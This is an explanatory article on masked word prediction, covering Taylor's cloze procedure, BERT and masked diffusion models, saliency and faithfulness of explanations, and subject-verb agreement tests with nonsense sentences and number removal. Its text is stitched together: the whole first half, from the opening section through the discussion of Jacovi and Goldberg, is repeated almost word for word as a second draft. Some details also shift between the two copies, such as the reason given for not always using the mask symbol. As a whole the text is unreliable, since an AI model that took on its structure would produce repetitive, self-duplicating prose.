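# Masked word prediction as a test of language models, and why a high score does not explain the predictions

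## How masked word prediction works, and what it would mean to explain a prediction

In masked word prediction, a language model fills in words that someone has hidden from a text. A language model is a computer program that has learned from large collections of writing to assign probabilities to words in context. Developers train some models on this task, hiding words in many sentences and adjusting the model until its predictions improve. Researchers also use it to test finished models, with blanks that require grammar, a fact about the world or a small inference. A model that fills most of the blanks correctly clearly has some ability, but it is harder to say whether its score also explains why it fills them as it does.

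Wilson L. Taylor (1953) proposed the exercise long before language models existed, as a way to measure how readable a piece of prose is. He called it the cloze procedure, after *closure*, the Gestalt psychology term for the way people mentally complete an unfinished shape. Given "Chickens cackle and ____ quack", almost any reader supplies *ducks*. Taylor took passages of about equal length, removed the same number of words from each, either at random or by striking out every fifth word or so, and had readers restore them. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) explain in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, a review of the method's history, that only the original word counts as correct, apart from small misspellings. The readers' combined score indicates how readable the passage is.

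Taylor distinguished his procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion test in a passage reproduced in Andy Matuschak's notes on the article (2022). A completion test measures what a person knows about particular points, so its writer chooses which words to remove. Researchers also handpick the blanks that test a language model's grammar or factual knowledge, even when they call these tests cloze tests.

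Doubts about what a cloze score measures also predate the models. The psychologist John Carroll argued in 1971 that the scores depended on redundancy in the words immediately around the blank, and that a reader could get them even on meaningless material if the grammatical cues remained. At least sixteen of the studies that Špetla and Foltýnek reviewed tested whether scores respond to context beyond the sentence, and all but three found that they do. This is a fair reply to Carroll's claim about immediate context, but it doesn't settle his larger worry that someone might fill the blanks without grasping the ideas that run through the passage.

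### From a hidden word to a score

The machine version of Taylor's test dates from 2018, when *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model of that name and cited the test as its inspiration. Earlier language models mostly predicted each word from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted a network that uses the words on both sides at once. But in a network with many layers, information about a word would then get back to its own position through its neighbours, and the model could simply copy the answer. Hiding the word from the model prevents this. Training a model to predict hidden words from the visible words on both sides is called masked language modelling.

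Take Taylor's sentence with *ducks* hidden. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT), and puts a special mask symbol where *ducks* stood. The network represents each position as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates every vector layer by layer with information from all the others. From the final vector at the masked position it computes a score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

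$$p(v \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the sentence with its blank, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with scores of 3 for *ducks*, 2 for *geese*, 1 for *they* and 0 for *turnips*. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 31.19, gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

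Training needs a number for how bad a prediction is, and that number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original word. With *ducks* at 0.64 the loss is 0.44. Had the original text read *geese*, it would have been 1.44. Averaged over the set $C$ of positions to predict, where $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

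After each batch of text, the training procedure changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$. No term in the formula describes how the network computed its probabilities.

Devlin and colleagues chose 15 percent of the positions at random for the model to predict. They replaced the chosen token with the mask symbol in 80 percent of cases, replaced it with a random token in 10 percent, and left it unchanged in the remaining 10 percent. They did not always use the mask symbol because it never appears in the ordinary text on which people later use the model. A passage of 200 tokens gives 30 predictions, on average 24 at masks, three at random tokens and three at unchanged tokens. The training text was a collection of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with 2.5 billion.

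When testing a model, researchers usually replace the loss with a measure that is easier to interpret. Masked-word accuracy is the share of blanks for which the expected word is the model's first guess (top-1) or among its first $k$ guesses (top-k). If the expected words in five blanks rank 1st, 1st, 2nd, 1st and 7th, top-1 accuracy is 60 percent and top-5 accuracy is 80 percent.

Top-1 accuracy is the same as Taylor's exact-word scoring, and it discards much of the model's output. *Ducks* counts as correct with a probability of 0.64, and it would also count with 0.30 if every other word had a lower probability. A model that ranks *geese* first gets no credit, even though *geese* also makes sense alongside chickens. Test designers limit this last problem by choosing blanks with a single good answer, or by reporting top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the expected word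 is among the model's k most probable words.

### Which models learn this way

BERT is now a historical model, but other models of its type, called encoders, are widely used. An encoder reads the whole sentence at once and learns by masked language modelling. ModernBERT, which appeared at the end of 2024, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts passages of up to 8,192 tokens, according to *moBERTo* (2026), which adapts it to Portuguese. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) gives its sizes as about 150 and 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). That is not much larger than BERT, whose two versions had 110 and 340 million. Another descendant, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) notes that mmBERT and the earlier Turkish encoders all train only on masked words, and instead trains its own model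 first on next-word prediction and then on masked words.

These models remain in use alongside far larger chatbots because they are fast and cheap to run for search, document classification and recognising names in text. *NeoMME* (2026) describes the Ettin project, which trained encoders and autoregressive models (GPT-type models, which predict each word from the words before it) with matched shapes, data order and recipes. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the autoregressive models did better at generating text. Autoregressive models can also be converted into masked-word predictors. The *Detour* paper does this with a small one, Gemma-3, by letting every position use the text on both sides, adding a mask symbol to the vocabulary and training with 30 percent of the tokens hidden.

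Masked diffusion models take the same exercise and make a text generator of it. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, presented LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens of training text. For each training text of $L$ tokens the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$, so that the model meets everything from an almost complete text to an almost empty one. The loss is

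$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions, $x_t$ the partly masked text and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over texts, rates and random choices of what to hide. The factor $1/t$ corrects for the number of blanks, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about ten and gives each a weight of 10, while a rate of 0.5 hides about fifty and gives each a weight of 2. Nam (2026), in *DLLM-JEPA*, writes the loss as a plain average over the masked positions, which comes to nearly the same thing apart from a constant factor of $L$.

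Because the masking rate varies, LLaDA's loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole texts, as Nie and colleagues point out, while BERT's is not. Lowering it therefore trains a model of complete texts as well as of single blanks. To write, LLaDA starts from a response of only masks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions (in one variant those with the highest probability), masks the rest again and repeats. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) reports such models with up to 100 billion parameters. A masked-word score for a diffusion model means little without the masking rate, because filling a blank in an otherwise complete sentence is a very different task from filling a blank among ninety others.

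### Predicting, holding information, and explaining

Accuracy on masked words measures how well a model predicts the blanks in the test, but it doesn't directly show what information the model's internal states hold. Researchers study that with probing classifiers, which are small separate programs trained to predict some property of the text from the vectors inside a trained network. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of Hewitt and Manning (2019), who found a linear transformation that recovers each word's depth in the syntactic tree from BERT's vector for that word. A successful probe establishes that the information is available, but not whether the network uses it to fill in a blank.

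A model's prediction is usually explained with a rationale, the set of input words said to support it. People can mark rationales by hand. In the sentence "Aeroflot's international fleet of 285 ____ is being repainted", from the benchmark of Shen and colleagues, the missing word must be a plural noun because of the number 285. The benchmark's annotators had to mark enough words for a person to make the correct prediction from those words alone, and leave out any word that wasn't needed.

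To extract a rationale from the model, researchers use a saliency method, which scores each input word for its importance to the prediction, and keep the highest-scoring words. The simplest method removes a word and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls. To use invented numbers, if removing *quack* from Taylor's sentence lowers the probability of *ducks* from 0.64 to 0.10, *quack* scores 0.54; if removing *cackle* lowers it to 0.60, *cackle* scores 0.04. This method goes wrong when cues overlap. In "Chickens cackle and ____ quack and waddle", either *quack* or *waddle* might be enough to predict *ducks*. Removing only one would then barely change the probability, so both would score near zero even though the prediction depends on having at least one of them.

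Attention weights are easier to obtain because the network already computes them, in every layer, to determine how much each position takes from each of the others. But in the upper layers a position's vector mixes information from many words, so a large weight on the position of *quack* does not necessarily mean that the prediction depends on the word *quack*.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, works on the vectors that represent the input words. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for the predicted word given the input $x$, and let $x'$ be a neutral input, for instance all zeros. The method moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and adds up, along the way, how sensitive the output is to each component $x_j$:

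$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method divides the whole change in output among the input words. But the division depends on the choice of $x'$, and no sentence is obviously neutral.

All three procedures score words, but a masked diffusion model's predictions depend on more than the visible words. He and colleagues trained one version in which masked positions can exchange information with each other and one in which they cannot. The first solved 80.2 percent of Sudoku puzzles and 96.9 percent of "Zebra" logic puzzles, while the second solved 68.1 and 71.5 percent. The network evidently does useful computation at masked positions, where there is no word yet to score.

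Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two standards for judging a rationale, plausibility and faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In experiments on masked words, this means how well the model's rationale agrees with the one that people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on. In their worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

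They argue, I think convincingly, that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

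## How masked word prediction works, and what it would mean to explain a prediction

In masked word prediction, a language model fills in words that have been hidden from a text. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in context, having learned them from large collections of writing. Developers train some models this way, hiding words in many sentences and adjusting the model until its predictions improve. Researchers also use the task to test trained models, with blanks that require grammar, a fact about the world or a small inference. A high score shows that a model can fill in most of the blanks correctly, but it is harder to say whether the score also explains why the model makes those predictions.

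The exercise is much older than language models. Wilson L. Taylor (1953) proposed it as a way to measure how readable a piece of prose is. He called it the cloze procedure, after *closure*, the Gestalt psychology term for how people mentally complete an unfinished shape. Given "Chickens cackle and ____ quack", almost any reader supplies *ducks*. Taylor took passages of about equal length, removed the same number of words from each, and had readers restore them. He chose the words with a table of random numbers or struck out every fifth word or so. Only the original word counts as correct, apart from small misspellings, as Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) explain in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, a review of the method's history. The readers' combined score indicates how readable the passage is.

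Taylor distinguished his procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion test in a passage that Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes on the article (2022). A completion test measures what a person knows about particular points, so the tester chooses which words to remove. Researchers also handpick the blanks that test a language model's grammar or factual knowledge, even when they call these cloze tests, and this selection matters a good deal.

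Doubts about what a cloze score measures are also older than the models. Carroll argued in 1971 that the scores depended on redundancy in the words right around the blank, and that a reader could earn them even on meaningless material if the grammatical cues remained. At least sixteen of the studies that Špetla and Foltýnek reviewed tested whether scores depend on context beyond the sentence, and all but three found that they do. These findings are a fair reply to the claim about immediate context, but they don't settle Carroll's larger worry that someone might fill the blanks without grasping the ideas that run through the passage.

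### From a hidden word to a score

The machine version of the cloze test dates from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Google model of that name and cited the test as its inspiration. Standard language models read in one direction and predicted each word from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted a network that uses the words on both sides at once. But in a network of many layers, information about a word would get back to its own position through its neighbours, and the model could simply copy the answer. Hiding the word prevents this. Training a model to predict hidden words from the visible words on both sides is called masked language modelling.

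Take Taylor's sentence with *ducks* hidden. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT), and puts a special mask symbol where *ducks* stood. The network represents each position as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates every vector layer by layer with information from all the others. From the final vector at the masked position it computes a score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

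$$p(v \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the sentence with its blank, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with scores of 3 for *ducks*, 2 for *geese*, 1 for *they* and 0 for *turnips*. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 31.19, gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

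Training needs a number for how bad a prediction is. That number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original word. With *ducks* at 0.64 the loss is 0.44. Had the original text read *geese*, it would have been 1.44. Averaged over the set $C$ of positions to predict, where $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

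After each batch of text, the training procedure changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$. The formula does not include how the network arrived at its probabilities.

Devlin and colleagues chose 15 percent of the tokens at random for the model to predict. Each chosen token had an 80 percent chance of being replaced by the mask symbol, a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random token, and a 10 percent chance of staying the same. They did not mask every chosen token because the mask symbol does not appear in the later training that fits the model to a particular task. A passage of 200 tokens therefore gives 30 predictions, with an average of 24 at masks, three at random tokens and three at unchanged tokens.

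For testing, researchers usually replace the loss with masked-word accuracy, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of blanks for which the expected word is the model's first guess (top-1) or among its first $k$ guesses (top-$k$). If the expected words in five blanks rank 1st, 1st, 2nd, 1st and 7th, top-1 accuracy is 60 percent and top-5 accuracy is 80 percent.

Top-1 accuracy is the same as Taylor's exact-word scoring, and it ignores much of the model's output. It counts *ducks* as correct at a probability of 0.64, and would also do so at 0.30 if no other word reached 0.30. A model that ranks *geese* first gets no credit, though *geese* also fits sensibly alongside chickens. Test designers can limit this last problem by choosing blanks with a single good answer, or by reporting top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the expected word is among the model's k highest-ranked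 words.

### Which models learn this way

BERT is now a historical model, but encoder models like it, which read the whole sentence at once and learn by masked language modelling, are still widely used. ModernBERT, released in 2024, was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and accepts passages of 8,192 tokens, according to *moBERTo* (2026), which adapts it to Portuguese. Its two sizes have about 150 and 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), so it is not much larger than BERT, which had versions with 110 and 340 million. Another descendant, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) notes that mmBERT and the earlier Turkish encoders all train purely on masked words, and instead uses a curriculum that moves from next-word prediction to masked words.

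These models are still used alongside far larger chatbots because they are fast and cheap to run for search, document classification and recognising names in text. *NeoMME* (2026) describes the Ettin project, which trained encoders and autoregressive models (GPT-type models, which predict each word from the words before it) with matched shapes, data order and recipes. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the autoregressive models did better at generating text. An autoregressive model can also be converted into a masked-word predictor. *Detour* does this with Gemma-3, a small autoregressive model, by letting every position draw on both sides, adding a mask symbol to the vocabulary and training with 30 percent masking.

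Masked diffusion models make a text generator out of the same exercise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, presented LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens of training text. For each training text the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$, so that the model meets everything from an almost complete text to an almost empty one. The loss is

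$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions, $x_t$ the partly masked text and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over texts, rates and random choices of what to hide. The factor $1/t$ corrects for the number of blanks, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about ten and gives each a weight of 10, while a rate of 0.5 hides about fifty and gives each a weight of 2. Nam (2026), in *DLLM-JEPA*, writes the loss as a plain average over the masked positions, which comes to nearly the same thing apart from a constant factor, the length of the text.

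Nie and colleagues point out that, because the masking rate varies, LLaDA's loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole texts, which BERT's loss is not. Lowering it therefore trains a model of complete texts as well as of single blanks. To generate text, LLaDA starts with a response made up entirely of masks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions (in one variant, those with the highest probability), masks the rest again and repeats. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, report diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters. A masked-word score for such a model means little without the masking rate, because filling a blank in an otherwise complete sentence is a very different task from filling a blank among ninety others.

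### Predicting, holding information, and explaining

Accuracy on masked words directly measures what a model can predict, at least for the blanks in the test. It does not show what information the model's internal states hold, or whether the model uses that information to fill in a blank. Researchers study what the internal states hold with probing classifiers, which are small separate programs trained to predict some property of the text from the vectors inside a trained network. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of Hewitt and Manning (2019), who learned a linear transformation that predicts each word's depth in the syntactic tree from its vector. A successful probe establishes that the information is available, but not whether the network uses it to fill in a blank.

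A particular prediction is usually explained with a rationale, the set of input words said to support it. People can mark rationales by hand. In the sentence "Aeroflot's international fleet of 285 ____ is being repainted", shortened here from the benchmark of Shen and colleagues, the missing noun must be plural because of the number 285. Annotators for the benchmark had to mark enough words for a person to make the correct prediction from those words alone, and leave out any that weren't needed.

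To extract a rationale from the model, researchers use a saliency method, which scores each input word by its importance to the prediction, and keep the highest-scoring words. The simplest method hides one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls. If hiding *quack* in Taylor's sentence lowers the probability of *ducks* from 0.64 to 0.10, *quack* scores 0.54; if hiding *cackle* lowers it to 0.60, *cackle* scores 0.04. (These numbers are invented.) This method goes wrong where cues overlap. In "Chickens cackle and ____ quack and waddle", either of the last two verbs might be enough for the model to predict *ducks*. Hiding only one would then change almost nothing, so both would score near zero even though the prediction depends on the pair.

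Attention weights are easier to obtain because the network already computes them in every layer to determine how much each position takes from each of the others. But in the upper layers, a position's vector already mixes information from many words, so a large weight on the position of *quack* does not necessarily mean that the prediction depends on the word *quack*.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, works on the vectors that represent the input words. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for the predicted word given the input $x$, and let $x'$ be a neutral input, for instance all zeros. The method moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and adds up, along the way, how sensitive the output is to each component $x_j$:

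$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method divides the whole change in output among the input words. But the division depends on $x'$, and no sentence is an obviously neutral choice.

In a masked diffusion model, a prediction depends on more than the visible words. He et al. compared a standard model, in which masked positions exchange information with each other, with one they trained without this exchange. Accuracy on Sudoku puzzles was 80.2 percent with the exchange and 68.1 percent without it; on "Zebra" logic puzzles, it was 96.9 percent with the exchange and 71.5 percent without it. The network evidently does useful computation at masked positions, where there is no word yet for an explanation to highlight.

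In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should separate two standards for judging an extracted rationale that they had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; for rationales, researchers measure it as agreement with the words that people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a prediction of a defendant's chance of reoffending, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

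Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users more successful does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Testing faithfulness therefore requires changing the model or its input. Erasure tests, for example, hide the supposedly important words and check whether the prediction gets worse.

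Explanations simplify, so none short of the full computation will pass every such test. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

### Two models with the same eight correct answers

To illustrate the gap between score and explanation, suppose a test has ten sentences of the form "The country of birth of Giulia Ferraro is ____". Eight of the people have names that fit their country of birth, like Ferraro, who was born in Italy. The other two have misleading names, like Ingrid Solberg, who was born in Peru.

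One model, the recall model, has stored the birthplaces of the eight people whose names fit their birthplaces. For anyone else, it guesses from the sound of the name. The other, the name model, has stored no birthplaces and always guesses from the sound. The sound is a heuristic, a shallow cue that often gives the right answer without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Both models fill in *Italy* for Ferraro and *Norway* for Solberg. Both score 80 percent, getting the same eight blanks right and making the same two mistakes.

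Would a longer test help? Suppose the recall model has stored the birthplaces of many other people besides. Everyone the tester might add then falls into one of four groups:

| Person | Recall model | Name model |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace stored, name fits | Right | Right |
| Birthplace not stored, name fits | Right | Right |
| Birthplace not stored, name misleads | Wrong | Wrong |
| Birthplace stored, name misleads | Right | Wrong |

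Testing a thousand more people with fitting names would leave the scores tied. The models score differently only on people with misleading names whose birthplaces the recall model has stored. If the tester picks ten new people with misleading names and the recall model has stored the birthplaces of eight, it scores 80 percent and the name model scores zero. If the recall model had no fallback, the scores would also differ on obscure people with fitting names, but there the name model would score higher.

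The general point is visible in the definition of top-1 accuracy. For $n$ blanks $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with expected words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a model $f$ scores

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model enters only through its outputs $f(x_i)$. Any other model with the same outputs on the same inputs gets the same score, whatever goes on inside it. The same holds for top-k accuracy if the rankings agree, and for the loss if the probabilities do.

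A high score on a broad and varied test is some evidence that a model isn't relying on shallow rules, because such rules fail somewhere. But the evidence comes only from blanks where the rule and the knowledge give different answers, and a very large test can contain hardly any. Somebody has to think of the rule first and then look for the cases it gets wrong. Pörner and colleagues did this for BERT in 2019 by filtering out the factual questions that are easy to answer from names alone, and BERT's precision dropped sharply, as Shen and colleagues recount.

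Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption they did not endorse. The two models in the example are a counterexample if "the same predictions" means the same on the ten test sentences, but not if it means the same on every possible input, since they make different predictions when names are misleading. Even on the second reading the assumption is doubtful, because a program that adds two single digits and a program that looks up the sum in a table of a hundred entries agree on every input they accept but work differently.

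In this case, a rationale would not distinguish a stored fact from a guess based on the sound of the name either. Both models depend on the person's name, so removing it ruins both predictions, and a human annotator would mark the name too. The explanation "It relied on the words *Giulia Ferraro*" is plausible, and faithful as far as it goes, but it is true of both models. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to swap in names that sound wrong for the place or intervene on the network's internal states, as causal tracing does by damaging the input and then restoring the states one at a time.

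## Grammar tests: choosing the right verb form for the blank

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subjects: one key *is* on the table, several keys *are*. In "The keys to the cabinet ____ on the table", an experimenter hides the verb and compares the probabilities that the model gives to its two forms. The model passes if

$$p(\textit{are} \mid \tilde{x}) > p(\textit{is} \mid \tilde{x})$$

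and guessing at random would pass half the time. Neither form has to be the model's first guess. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to *were*, 0.25 to *are* and 0.05 to *is*. Top-1 accuracy counts an error if the original word was *are*, but the agreement test counts a pass. It would also count a pass at 0.051 against 0.050.

The word *cabinet* makes the test harder. In short sentences the noun nearest to the verb is usually the subject, so a model could do well by matching the verb to the nearest noun before it. Here that shortcut gives *is*. Linguists call a noun like *cabinet* an attractor, or distractor, because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number (one is singular, the other plural). Like the misleading names in the birthplace example, it makes the rule and the shortcut give different answers.

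### BERT's scores

In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) ran this test on BERT with sentences from three earlier studies. He expected poor results because the network's only built-in information about word order is a marker for each word's position. On Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected in 2016, the smaller BERT chose the right form 97 percent of the time, both in the 24,031 sentences with one distracting noun and in the 254 with four. All the nouns between subject and verb differed in number from the subject, so the nearest-noun heuristic would have failed on every sentence.

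The second set came from Marvin and Linzen, who built sentences from templates in 2018 and also tested people on them. BERT scored 85 percent on sentences like "The plate near the glasses breaks", the same as people. When a clause separated the subject from the verb, as in "The cat that chases the mice runs", BERT scored 84 percent and people scored 88. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, had scored 57 and 56 percent on the two types of sentence. Goldberg warns against comparing the two networks directly, because BERT was trained on more text and its input also included the words after the verb.

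BERT can fill a mask only with a single vocabulary entry, so he also dropped 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs because they needed *swims* or *admires*, which its vocabulary lacked. He dropped the Wikipedia sentences whose verb was *is* or *are*, because a noun after the verb can reveal the answer, as *tools* does in "The keys ____ tools".

The third set tested whether BERT depended on meaning. Gulordava and colleagues had replaced the content words in natural sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. BERT scored 83 percent on 383 of these pairs. Goldberg saw the combined results as a sign of real syntactic generalisation, though only 72 of the nonsense pairs had a distracting noun.

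The agreement test has the advantage of using the model's own prediction and training nothing new. A probing classifier always leaves some doubt about whether the model held the information or the classifier learned the task by itself. The two verb forms also have the same meaning, so knowing about keys and tables favours neither of them. Because the test compares only these two forms, a model is not penalised if it gives a higher probability to *were* or *lay*. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so the comparison depends only on the difference between the scores $z_{\textit{are}}$ and $z_{\textit{is}}$.

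The contrast isolates grammatical number, but the model may not have got the number from the subject. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, extended the test to other languages and other kinds of agreement, and found that BERT still did well, though slightly less so as distance and distractors increased. They note that other cues often remain after masking. If the experimenter hides a French noun, for example, the determiner in front of it still shows whether it is singular or plural.

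### Replacing the familiar words

A model can also use familiar word pairs as a shortcut. If it has often met *dogs* near *bark*, it could choose *bark* in "The dogs near the man ____" without working out which noun is the subject. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested for this with far more nonsense sentences than Goldberg used. They filled each of nine templates from Marvin and Linzen 10,000 times with words drawn at random from 2,636 noun pairs and 444 verb pairs, producing sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects" and "The pepper falls and pulls". Half the subjects were singular and half plural, and any noun between the subject and verb had the opposite number from the subject.

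In templates without a distracting noun, BERT's accuracy mostly fell only slightly. In the four templates with one, it fell close to the chance level of 50 percent. Goldberg had reported scores between 84 and 89 percent for the same four constructions with sensible words.

BERT also made errors on one template without a distractor. In "The prisons insist the surprise happens", a reader might at first take *the surprise* as the object of *insist*. Adding *that* after *insist* removes the ambiguity, and BERT then reliably chose the right form.

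A score near 50 percent also shows that BERT was not simply matching the verb to the distractor, because the nearest-noun heuristic would have scored close to zero on these sentences. BERT may have matched the verb to the subject in some sentences and to the distractor in others. Or it may have favoured either singular or plural verbs throughout, which also gives 50 percent on a balanced set.

BERT scored higher on Goldberg's nonsense pairs, getting 81 percent with one distractor. He had only 63 such pairs, but the margin of error, about ten points either way, is too small to explain the gap. His sentences came from natural text with its grammatical words left in place, and some of those words may have shown whether the subject was singular or plural. Lasri and colleagues used short templates and only determiners that fit both numbers, such as *the* and *my*. Their data may also have flaws.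 Of the nine randomly picked examples in their appendix, one has "The bombings that the tune picks flows" marked as correct, and another contains "the cage examine". These may be misprints, but if such errors are common, they would lower the scores for two of the four distractor templates. The examples for the other two are sound.

A second experiment changed one word at a time in natural Wikipedia sentences that fit the templates. In sentences with a distractor, replacing the subject or the distractor made little difference. Replacing the hidden verb or a word close to it hurt predictions much more. In "The mouse that the cats chase runs", the verb *chase* belongs to a separate clause and doesn't affect whether *runs* or *run* is correct, yet replacing words in that position made predictions worse. BERT also often did better on Wikipedia sentences, which were in its training data, than on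 Marvin and Linzen's equally sensible new ones. The most likely explanation is that BERT uses heuristics that depend partly on particular words and give the same answers as the grammatical rule on ordinary text.

BERT may still have learned some grammar, since it handled nonsense sentences well in the simpler constructions. Lasri and colleagues point out that nearby words may also lead people to make errors, and some linguists hold that human grammar is tied to particular words and phrases. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) proposes that familiar word pairings might help a model learn the rule, but testing this requires training new models. The results on nonsense sentences do undermine the inference that, because BERT scored 97 percent on Wikipedia sentences, it learned a rule that works whatever the words are.

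### Removing number from the network

To choose between *is* and *are*, BERT needs information about grammatical number at the blank, but its accuracy doesn't show how that information gets there. A probe can detect the information, but it can't show on its own that BERT uses it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) therefore removed the information and checked how this affected BERT's choice of verb form.

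They trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural using BERT's vectors, which have 768 components. Such a classifier amounts to a direction $\theta$ in the space of vectors: the further a vector $r$ points along $\theta$, the more confidently the classifier calls the word singular. The next step subtracts that part of the vector:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

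With two components instead of 768, let $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $r = (2, 1)$. Then $\theta^{\top} r$ is 10 and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is 25, so the procedure subtracts 0.4 times $(3, 4)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. This vector is perpendicular to $\theta$, so the old classifier can no longer use it to distinguish singular from plural. A new classifier might still detect grammatical number along another direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure until no linear classifier could. For nouns, this meant removing between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered vector and measured how often BERT still chose the right verb form.

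The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the researchers removed information about grammatical number at one layer, from either the subject noun or the blank. Layer 0 is the word's vector before the first of BERT's twelve layers.

| Layer | Removed from the subject | Removed from the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
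| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

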